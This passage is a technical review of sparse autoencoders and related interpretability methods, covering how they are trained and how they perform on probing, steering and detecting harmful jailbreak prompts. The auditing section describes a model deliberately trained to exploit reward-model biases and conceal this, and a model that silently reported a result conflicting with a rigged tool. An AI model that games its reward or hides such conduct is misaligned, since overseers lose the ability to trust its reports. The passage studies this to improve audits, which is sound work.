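where y is the model's normal prediction, ŷ is its prediction with the reconstruction in place, and φ weights the L1 penalty. Nothing in this loss compares the reconstruction with the activation. The gradient of the first term passes back through every later layer, so training takes all the downstream readers into account. The second term keeps the sparsity prior.

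In the earlier example of a layer that computes the absolute value of x, the two neurons hold (1, 0) when x = 1. An ordinary autoencoder represents this with its "x is positive" latent at a value of 1. But the next layer uses only the sum of the neurons, so an end-to-end autoencoder can use one latent along (1, 1) for both signs of x. If that latent's direction has length one, it needs a value of only 0.71 to produce (½, ½), which has the same sum as (1, 0). This would be a large error under an ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction loss, but it doesn't change the next layer's output.

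The table compares three autoencoders at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that damage the model's predictions by roughly the same amount.

| Training objective | Active latents per token (L0) | Latents in use | Rise in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

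When Braun and colleagues held L0 fixed instead, both new kinds of autoencoder increased the loss by less than 45 per cent of the increase caused by the ordinary kind. So more than half of the ordinary kind's loss increase at a given sparsity was avoidable in this model. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the ordinary autoencoders more latents or more data did not noticeably improve them. The baseline was an L1-trained ReLU autoencoder, which suffers from shrinkage, so the gap might be smaller with a newer design.

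### The same output by a different route

A reconstruction can match the model's output while changing how later layers compute it. Suppose an attention head adds the first coordinate of an activation to the score for the token "are", and a later MLP layer adds the second. The activation (3, 1) then gives a score of 4. With one latent for each coordinate, the L1 penalty is also 4. A single latent along (1, 1) can produce (2, 2), which gives the same score with a penalty of only 2.83. The loss therefore favours the single latent, but an explanation based on it would be wrong about the head, which contributes 3 with the original activation and 2 with the reconstruction.

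Braun and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. Autoencoders trained only on the model's output moved the activations at every later layer much further from their normal values than ordinary autoencoders did. Two output-trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed also learned quite different dictionaries, which suggests that many sets of directions can produce the same output.

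To discourage such detours, the team added a loss term for the squared error between the model's normal activations at each later layer and its activations with the reconstruction in place. In the example, this term would penalise the change in what the head contributes. It brought the errors in later layers close to those of an ordinary autoencoder and made the dictionaries similar across seeds, but L0 rose from 27.5 to 36.8, still about half that of the ordinary autoencoder.

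The added term brings back some of the original problem, because it also measures errors by their squared length. The residual stream carries information forward whether or not anything uses it, so dropping an unused direction creates an error at every later layer too, unless a later layer erases it. Dropping the direction is still penalized less than in ordinary training. Braun and colleagues found that the ordinary autoencoder faithfully represented one direction that had little effect on the output, while the new one did not.

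Neither version resolves the colour and shape example, because the factored and merged dictionaries both leave the output and all later activations unchanged. Only the L1 penalty distinguishes them, and it is lower for the merged one. Training on the output can therefore identify which information the later layers use, but not how they divide it into features.

### Choosing latents by their estimated effect

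In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) kept the usual reconstruction loss but changed the rule for choosing which latents are active. They had found that errors of the same length could differ by up to a factor of 1,000 in their effect on a model's loss, depending on direction.

If latent i has the value zᵢ and the direction dᵢ, a gradient SAE replaces TopK's ranking by zᵢ with a ranking by

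zᵢ(1 + β|dᵢ·g|),

where g is the gradient of the language model's loss at that activation. The product of zᵢ and |dᵢ·g| estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were off. The researchers set β to 100,000 because these gradients are tiny. Suppose one latent has a value of 3 and a slope |dᵢ·g| of 0.000002, and another has a value of 1 and a slope of 0.00005. Their scores are 3.6 and 6, so the smaller latent wins a place that it would have lost under TopK.

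Only the selected latents contribute to the reconstruction and receive updates, so over time the dictionary shifts towards influential directions. The number of active latents is still fixed at k, so TopK's sparsity prior is unchanged.

On GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK autoencoders and did slightly less damage to the model's predictions. The largest difference was in steering. For each latent, Olmo and colleagues found the tokens that score highest when its direction is multiplied by the model's output matrix, then added the direction to activations in arbitrary contexts. The probability of those tokens rose on average more than five times as much as with TopK latents, while other tokens gained less. The strongest latents of the two kinds were similar, but fewer of the gradient SAE's latents had no effect. Three human raters found the two kinds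 about equally interpretable.

This is good evidence that the gradients help filter out inert latents. It is weaker evidence about the model's own units, because the test measures only whether a direction promotes the tokens it already points to. Olmo and colleagues say that steering more abstract behaviour still needs study.

A gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes, and the method ignores curvature. If the loss is nearly flat around an activation, the gradient may be close to zero in a direction where a larger change would matter a lot. The ranking does not prevent merging either. If "red" and "square" affect the loss in the same direction, a merged latent's estimated effect is the sum of theirs, so it ranks highly and takes up only one of the k places.

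Olmo and colleagues also report that end-to-end latents seemed to have less influence on the output than ordinary ones, despite their training. Lee and Heimersheim suggested this happens because end-to-end autoencoders reach their objective by using parts of activation space where real activations don't normally lie.

### Predicting a layer's output from its input

A transcoder imitates an MLP layer instead of reconstructing an activation. As Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it, a transcoder is a much wider MLP with sparse hidden units. If the original layer turns the input x into the output y, training minimises

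‖y − b − f₁(x)d₁ − f₂(x)d₂ − …‖²,

together with some rule that keeps most of the latents fᵢ(x) at zero.

This adds information about one downstream reader of x, the MLP layer itself. If a direction in x doesn't affect the layer's output, it doesn't help to predict y, so representing it wouldn't reduce the transcoder's error. In the earlier example where the reading layer computes 0.01a + 10b, a transcoder with room for one direction would keep B, which varies less but affects the output more. But training still measures errors in y by their squared length, without any information about the layers that read y.

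In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of the MLP at that layer and every later layer. When several layers build up a feature together, a single latent can represent it, whereas separate transcoders would each need their own latent for it.

Both kinds can still divide a computation wrongly, because sparsity continues to decide between solutions with the same outputs. Suppose a layer reads colour and shape separately and writes one direction for each. A transcoder can give "red square" its own latent,

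ReLU(red + square − 1),

where each property is 1 if present and 0 if absent. This equals 1 for red squares and 0 for the other three kinds of object. If the latent writes the red and square directions together, and the transcoder has a similar latent for each other object, it predicts the layer's output perfectly with one active latent. The two latents that match the layer's own computation would make it less sparse.

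The mistake shows up on inputs unlike the training data, such as something red with no shape. The layer writes the red direction, but the transcoder writes nothing, because its latents for red squares and red circles both equal ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0. Perfect predictions on the training data therefore don't show that the transcoder computes its output the way the layer does.

Optimizing for sparsity can also split a single feature. Suppose one neuron writes a direction for all French text and another adds a little for French poetry. A faithful transcoder then needs two active latents on French poetry. A transcoder with separate latents for "French prose" and "French poetry" needs only one on each token, although the same neuron in the original layer produces most of what both latents write.

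### Sparse connections between latents

Farnik and colleagues' Jacobian SAEs keep the activations on both sides of an MLP layer and make the relationship between them part of the objective. They train one TopK autoencoder on the layer's input x and another on its output y. For each pair of latents, they calculate Jᵢⱼ, the rate at which output latent i changes as input latent j changes. The loss is

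‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) × (sum of all |Jᵢⱼ|).

This adds a second sparsity prior. The usual prior is that each token should involve few latents, and the second is that the connections between those latents should also be few or weak. Chughtai and Bushnaq similarly suggest that features of the model are the ones that give it the simplest graph.

Suppose a layer passes colour and shape on unchanged, and the output autoencoder has one latent for each. If the input autoencoder also has one latent for each, a red square produces two connections of strength 1, for a total of 2. If the input autoencoder's two active latents instead point at 45 degrees to the colour and shape directions, each affects both output latents, giving four connections of strength 0.71 and a total of 2.83. The penalty on this total therefore favours the input dictionary that lines up with the layer's outputs.

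The method calculates connections only between active latents. With k latents active on each side, it needs k² connections for each token, or 1,024 when k = 32. Calculating every connection would be impractical, because 32,000 latents on each side form about a billion pairs per token. The researchers also derived a shortcut for the type of MLP that GPT-2 uses. Training the pair of autoencoders took about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder.

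On Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the penalty greatly reduced the number of strong connections. With a suitable λ, the autoencoders preserved the model's predictions almost as well as ordinary ones, and their latents had similar interpretability scores. Too strong a penalty harmed the output autoencoder much more than the input one.

A rate of change could miss the effect of a larger intervention, so the team tested it by lowering active input latents, whose median value was 2.5, by 1. For 97.7 per cent of pairs of input and output latents, the rate predicted the size of the change in the output latent almost exactly. Most of the relationships were nearly linear, and the penalty made this more common, so part of the simplicity comes from which latents training selected.

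The team also compared the trained transformers with randomised ones. Connections were much sparser in the trained transformers, and the penalty made a larger difference there. Connection sparsity therefore seems to reflect something learned in training. This is encouraging because, in an earlier experiment, average interpretability scores were nearly the same for the largest trained transformer and its randomised versions.

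However, the penalty adds up connections separately on each token rather than counting the edges in the model's overall graph. In the earlier example with ten shapes, a later feature for anything red needs ten edges from the merged dictionary, but only one is active at a time. In the example of a layer that passes colour and shape on unchanged, merging the two properties in both autoencoders leaves one connection of strength 1 for a red square. This lowers the penalty from 2 to 1, so it would favour the merged dictionaries even if the rest of the model read colour and shape separately.

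Farnik and colleagues' version also covers only one MLP layer at a time and doesn't handle attention. They expected it to be fairly easy to extend the method to the gated MLPs in most newer models.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition starts from the model's weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are the natural place to look for them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, and tested it on three toy models. This method represented each mechanism as a vector as large as the whole network, which made it very computationally demanding, and it required researchers to choose in advance how many mechanisms each input should use.

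Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, used much smaller pieces. They wrote each weight matrix W as a sum,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … .

Each piece takes the dot product of the incoming activation with v and multiplies u by the result. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition.

On each input, a small auxiliary network estimates an importance gᵢ between 0 and 1 for each piece. The method then multiplies the piece by a random number between gᵢ and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish completely. Training runs the network with these altered weights and has four objectives:

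- The intact pieces should add up to the original weights.
- The network should give its usual output when the method alters every layer at once.
- It should also do so when the method alters one layer at a time, which makes training less noisy.
- The importance values should be as small as possible.

Together, these objectives aim to identify weights that the network doesn't need for a given input. The method keeps a sparsity prior, but it assumes that each input needs only a few parts of the network, rather than that the activations combine only a few directions.

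The random shrinking matters for the colour and shape example. If a weight matrix copies colour and shape without any nonlinearity, and is split into one piece for each colour and each shape, a red square needs two pieces. The others contribute nothing because their dot products with the red square's activations are zero. To merge these pieces properly, the method would need a piece that responds to a red square and to none of the other three objects. No direction v can do this. The activations for a red square and a blue circle add up to the same vector as those for a red circle and a blue square, so their dot products with v must have the same sum. If v gives 0 for the other three objects, it must also give 0 for the red square.

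Merged pieces for other objects would therefore respond to red squares too, and their unwanted contributions would have to cancel. The network could work with all of these pieces present or all of them absent, but if they shrank by different random amounts, their contributions would no longer cancel. The method would have to count the pieces as important, making the merged solution less sparse than the factored one. If the network does have a neuron for red squares, the weights into and out of that neuron are different, and a merged piece could be correct. Unlike a sparse code for the activations, this method can account for that difference.

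Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms in every toy model they tried, including two that were very hard to decompose with the attribution-based version. Because they knew the mechanisms in advance, they could tell which pieces belonged together. In a larger model, one mechanism may have pieces in several layers, and researchers need another method to group them.

### Parameter decomposition on a language model

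Random shrinking can fail to expose fragile cancellations among many pieces. Suppose that, of 100 pieces judged unimportant, 50 each add 0.1 to an output and 50 each subtract 0.1. When the method shrinks each piece by an independent random amount, the typical error is only about 0.3, but removing just the negative pieces would produce an error of 5.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, addressed this by also searching for harmful combinations. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition, uses gradients to find which permitted amounts of shrinking change the output most, then trains the pieces to withstand them. It also penalizes pieces the network needs on many inputs, which helps separate mechanisms that have ended up in one piece.

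They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which appears to be the largest whole model anyone has analyzed with parameter decomposition. It is about the size of the smaller model that Cunningham and colleagues studied with sparse autoencoders in 2023. Gao and colleagues had already trained an autoencoder on the much larger GPT-4 in 2024.

On this model, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey report a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders and cross-layer transcoders achieved, with similar interpretability and less feature splitting. The method also decomposed attention layers into pieces that span several heads, a kind of computation other methods have struggled with. In a proof of concept, the researchers used their understanding of the pieces to manually edit the model's emoticon predictions.

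They argue that transcoders also have the disadvantage of replacing the network's computation with a different kind of function. This makes it hard to turn a transcoder's explanation into an edit of the original weights, or to predict what the model will do on different data. The red object without a shape illustrates the second problem. Pieces that add up to the actual weights avoid that problem in principle, although their importance is still estimated from a particular set of text.

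The announcement of the method describes it as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Success on a 67-million-parameter model makes this plausible but doesn't demonstrate it. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version doubted that full explanations of transformers can be sparse, because "things don't seem very sparse in Transformers". In the neuron results, large models needed about a fifth of their neurons on each token, which gives this doubt some support. A rank-one piece can combine several neurons, so the number of necessary pieces might be much smaller. If it isn't, the method will have the same problem with its sparsity assumption as a sparse autoencoder, even though it looks for the model's computation in the right place.

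### Directions defined by their effect on words

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a dictionary based on what activations cause a model to say. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain has a small store of information that many separate processes can read. The researchers looked for something similar in language models.

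The Jacobian lens measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. It averages these rates of change over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for each layer. Multiplying J by the output matrix W_U gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. If v is the direction for "spider", adding a small change e to the activation raises the score of "spider" by about v·e on average, either immediately or later in the text.

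The lens therefore takes its directions from the layers that follow, instead of learning them from the statistics of the activations. The researchers use sparsity only to work out which of these directions an activation contains. There are more directions than dimensions, so the answer isn't unique. They use sparse coding in the strict sense, looking for a non-negative combination of a few directions, usually no more than 25, that comes close to the activation.

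The main experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested whether this part of an activation has a special role. The researchers obtained a vector for each concept by recording the activation after the prompt "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a sparse combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens component accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance.

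They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped one concept for another, such as soccer for rugby. When they swapped only the lens components, the new concept reached the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials. When they swapped only the remainders, which held the other 93 per cent or so of the variance, it did so in 5 per cent. Swapping the lens directions succeeded in 88 per cent.

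Even the remainder's small effect seems to have passed through the lens directions, because it disappeared when Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the remainders while holding the relevant lens components at their original values in all layers.

This is one of the clearest cases in which variance is a poor guide to what later layers use. Training an autoencoder to minimise squared error puts little weight on a component with 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. But the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size. This component is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so the rescaling enlarged it nearly four times as much as the remainder. The result shows that the lens component has far more effect for its size, but not that it has 12 times the effect of the remainder in an ordinary activation.

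It is also partly true by construction, since the method selected these directions by their effect on the model's words. A more demanding test used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping the lens directions for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. Across 90 such questions, swapping only the lens component of a separately estimated concept vector produced the new answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the lens component from changing. The lens directions therefore affect at least some of the model's reasoning, as well as its final choice of words.

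Many later computations can use the same direction. In prompts about countries, months, animals and numbers, the researchers replaced one item's direction with another's, making the same replacement whatever the question. Replacing France with China, for example, changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, the model's top answer matched the new item in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacement. In the middle layers, the next MLP layer amplified lens directions about ten times as much as random ones, but it did not favor the output directions of individual neurons in this way.

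The method still leaves out a large part of the model. Each direction belongs to one token in the vocabulary, so the method mostly finds single-token concepts, although the researchers describe extensions to longer words and phrases. Averaging over contexts also hides effects that change sign. If a direction promotes a word in half of all contexts and suppresses it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero. Shafran and Geva found directions whose effects reverse in this way.

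More importantly, the lens identifies directions by their effect on verbal output, but later layers also use activations for other purposes. In one experiment, researchers swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, so the computation that chose the language of the next word must have relied on some other part of the activation.

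## Tests on practical tasks

Since a language model's true features are unknown, researchers also test whether a dictionary helps with practical tasks. If latents are the units a model computes with, they should make it easier to detect what the model represents and to change how it behaves. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues argue in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that success on a real task is hard to fake, provided the comparison includes strong alternatives.

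### Probes on latents

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property of the text from a model's activations. An ordinary linear probe for Gemma-2-9B has a weight for each of 3,584 dimensions. With only 20 labelled examples, many sets of weights classify all of them correctly, and most rely on accidental differences between the examples. If a single latent tracked the property, the researcher would only need to choose a threshold. Sparse codes should therefore help most when labelled data are scarce or flawed.

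With plenty of good data, there is less reason to expect latents to help. An autoencoder computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, though they can make some of it easier to use. For example, on the earlier circle of weekdays, no straight line separates Monday and Thursday from the other five days, but a probe could add up the latents for those two days.

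Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They took Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text and computed its latents with Gemma Scope autoencoders. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the activation itself and a small neural network.

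The researchers asked what SAE probes would add for someone who already had the other methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. The score was the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, SAE probes scored best on validation data and were selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them as an option slightly lowered the average test score. Adding an option can lower the score because a method sometimes does best on validation data by luck. The team then cut the training data to as few as two examples, and separately varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent. SAE probes were selected for up to 40 tasks, again with no average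 improvement. Flipping up to half the training labels made the validation data unreliable too, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe had no meaningful advantage on average.

On eight tasks, the test texts differed systematically from the training texts. For example, the team changed the language of the sentences or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression on these tasks. One reason was a poor choice of latents. A probe for the phrase "living room" included a latent labeled as relating to scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent with the most relevant label raised the AUC by 0.024 on that task and by 0.052 on another.

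Dictionary size hardly mattered, but probes worked better on autoencoders with a higher L0, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's suspicion that most public autoencoders are too sparse. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks like these.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on probes for detecting harmful user requests. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks, which are additions designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. They tested the probes on prompts from other datasets with other jailbreaks. They expected sparse probes to generalise well because a probe that used only a few latents, for concepts such as danger or violence, would be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training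 data.

An ordinary linear probe generalized better than the probes on autoencoder latents, with an AUC of about 0.999 on the new kind of prompt. The best single latent could not separate even the training prompts. A probe on about 20 latents could, and it also worked on unseen prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the new kind. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

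The researchers also trained ordinary probes on the full reconstructions, which removes the limit on how many latents a probe can use. Compared with probes on the original activations, the AUC fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones. The reconstructions had lost information the probe needed to generalise, so on new prompts it ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one about 5 per cent of the time, up from 0.1 per cent with the original activations.

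The DeepMind team deprioritised basic research on sparse autoencoders because of their own negative results and those of other teams. They planned to work instead on comparing models, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on reasoning models. They no longer expected the method to transform interpretability, though they didn't call it useless, and they suspected that the field had over-invested in it.

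Sparse autoencoders did help the researchers debug their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing these flaws improved the ordinary probes too, so the comparison of final scores understates the autoencoders' contribution. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an autoencoder, by reading the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest.

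In the comments on the DeepMind post, Sam Marks of Anthropic objected that even a perfect dictionary might fail this test. The experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and they might not, even if the autoencoder had found every feature. He thought it would be fairer to let people read the labels and decide which latents a classifier may use. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that he would have accepted a small gap, but that a large one implies a failure to find the right concepts.

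Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept might differ slightly from the one in the dataset. A latent that matched the model's concept exactly would then score lower than a probe fitted to the dataset's labels, even though the latent described the model better. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it is about to refuse. This seems a better test of whether latents are the model's own units, because the model's behaviour determines the correct labels.

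### Steering and detection on AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and steering. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. For steering, another language model gave the output three ratings from 0 to 2, based on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

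The table shows averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations (Δμ) | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
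| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Much of the detection gap comes from bad labels. The concepts were taken from the latents' own labels, but the latents with those labels detected them with an AUC of only 0.695. Using 144 labelled examples to choose the latent instead raised the AUC to 0.917. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But even the better latents only roughly matched a word-counting classifier, which scored 0.914.

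Better labels did not improve steering. The latents chosen for detection steered slightly worse than the original ones, and linear probes, which were among the best detectors, steered worse still. This agrees with the earlier evidence that directions that detect a concept well can be poor for changing it.

Δμ also did far worse than prompting even though it doesn't use a sparse code, so the sparsity prior can't explain the whole gap. ReFT-r1 did much better with a single direction. Part of its training objective is to make the model produce text containing the concept, so its training takes the later layers into account. Training through the later layers isn't enough by itself, since another method that did so scored only 0.026.

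*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA on AxBench when a supervised procedure selects and labels the latents. This is a considerable improvement on the original result, but LoRA itself scored well below prompting, and a supervised procedure requires the concept to be specified in advance. The paper also found evidence that high sparsity may not be crucial for successful steering.

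### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the negative results come from using sparse autoencoders for the wrong task. In probing and steering, the researcher starts with a concept and can use labelled examples or a prompt. Those methods help less when the researcher doesn't know which concept matters, and a dictionary then provides a long list of candidates to search.

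To study which news headlines attract readers, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on vectors that represent whole headlines, picked the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than prompting a language model directly, topic modelling or counting phrases did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

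Researchers can test a hypothesis suggested by an autoencoder latent without using the autoencoder. Suppose a latent for protests is active on only 60 of the 100 headlines that mention a protest. A language model can find all 100, and the researchers can compare their clicks with those of the other headlines. The 40 headlines the latent missed do not affect this comparison, because the latent was only needed to suggest the hypothesis. A monitor for harmful prompts that relied on a latent with the same miss rate would let 40 per cent of them through.

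This is a good argument that sparse autoencoders are useful, but it makes their usefulness weaker evidence about the model. The headline study would have been just as successful if the latents had described patterns in headlines that no language model uses in its computation. Smith and colleagues similarly note that researchers looking for flaws in a dataset could use an autoencoder from a different model, since these researchers want to learn about the data.

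Another example from Peng and colleagues does concern a model's computation. Researchers at Anthropic used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to study how Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model began the second, a unit for "rabbit" was active, along with one for words that rhyme with "it". This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and the researchers confirmed it with interventions. The precise label mattered because a unit for animals in general wouldn't have revealed the planned word.

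Peng and colleagues accept that some researchers consider acting on known concepts more important. They also don't rule out that sparse autoencoders will become competitive at it.

### Sparse autoencoders in model audits

Sparse autoencoders should suit auditing, because auditors often don't know what they are looking for. Anthropic has tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation. The researchers first trained it on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. The documents listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. An auditor succeeds by discovering that the model knows it is exploiting them.

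*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier results from this game. Automated auditors could win with an autoencoder trained on the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text. Marks also says that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, was a good baseline in the game.

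During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used latents to check an explanation of one of the model's answers. They had rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Another method suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers then used latents to trace what contributed to the reported number. A latent for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it contributed more than a latent for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the tool's output. A probe for deception could not have provided such a specific explanation, though this one covers only a single answer.

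### Descriptions in place of sparse codes

The other method was a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads the description and produces a vector R(z). Training minimises

‖h − R(z)‖².

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer R(z) is to h. The trained NLAs explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

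An NLA assumes that a few hundred words can capture an activation, where sparse coding uses a sparsity prior. The loss above doesn't require those words to make sense to people, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries of text and then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far. Without the training on summaries, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved.

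The training target is still the activation, so the complaint about neglecting later layers applies here too. A description can include information that no later layer uses. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it might infer things from an activation that the original model never computed. Bricken and colleagues chose a weak encoder for their sparse autoencoder partly to avoid this risk. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that the verbaliser has limited scope for such inferences because it receives only one activation, not the whole text.

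They also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does. For the couplet about the rabbit, they edited the description to refer to a mouse, turned the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. With a strong enough change, the second line ended in words such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

NLA descriptions often contain false details. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain it. General themes were more often right than specific claims, and claims that recurred at several tokens were also more often right. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way.

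For the auditing game in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder at the same layer, on generic text without the invented documents. They report that auditors with the NLA found the hidden motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, even without access to the model's training data. Auditors without the NLA succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. They also report that sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any configuration. The autoencoders' latents revealed individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

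This result counts against Peng and colleagues' more optimistic claims, because the auditors were looking for an unknown concept. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the sparsity prior, because both halves of the NLA started with the weights of the model under audit, which had already learned the invented documents, while the sparse autoencoder built its dictionary from generic text. NLAs are also expensive, and auditors with one still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. When auditors could search only the pretraining data, which included the documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

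### Possible causes of failure

Poor results on a task could mean that the sparsity prior is wrong, that reconstructing the activation is the wrong target, that training found a bad solution, or that even a perfect dictionary wouldn't help with that task. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation applied to their experiment. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder might have missed some of the relevant concepts, learned them imprecisely, or represented misleading patterns just as clearly. They guess that several of these were true.

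The changes researchers have tried don't isolate the cause either. Raising L0 relaxes the sparsity prior but also improves reconstruction, and either effect could explain the better probes. Fine-tuning on chat data closed about half the gap to ordinary probes without changing the prior or the reconstruction target, so poor training was probably part of the problem. NLAs keep the target and drop the sparsity prior, but they also replace a small encoder with a large language model.

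A more informative experiment would compare autoencoders with the same architecture, L0 and training data, some trained to reconstruct the activation and others to preserve the model's output, as in Braun and colleagues' work. If the second group did better at steering and at predicting the model's behaviour, the reconstruction target would be at least part of the problem. To test the sparsity prior, researchers could vary L0 while adjusting the dictionary size to keep reconstruction error constant. The experiments on probing, harmful intent and AxBench all used autoencoders trained to reconstruct activations, so they can't show how much a different target would help.

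Good scores would also need careful interpretation, because in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, autoencoders with random dictionary directions classified text with a single latent almost as well as trained ones. Steering is a more direct test because its success depends on how later layers respond. But the best method on AxBench was prompting, which doesn't require knowing the model's internal units.
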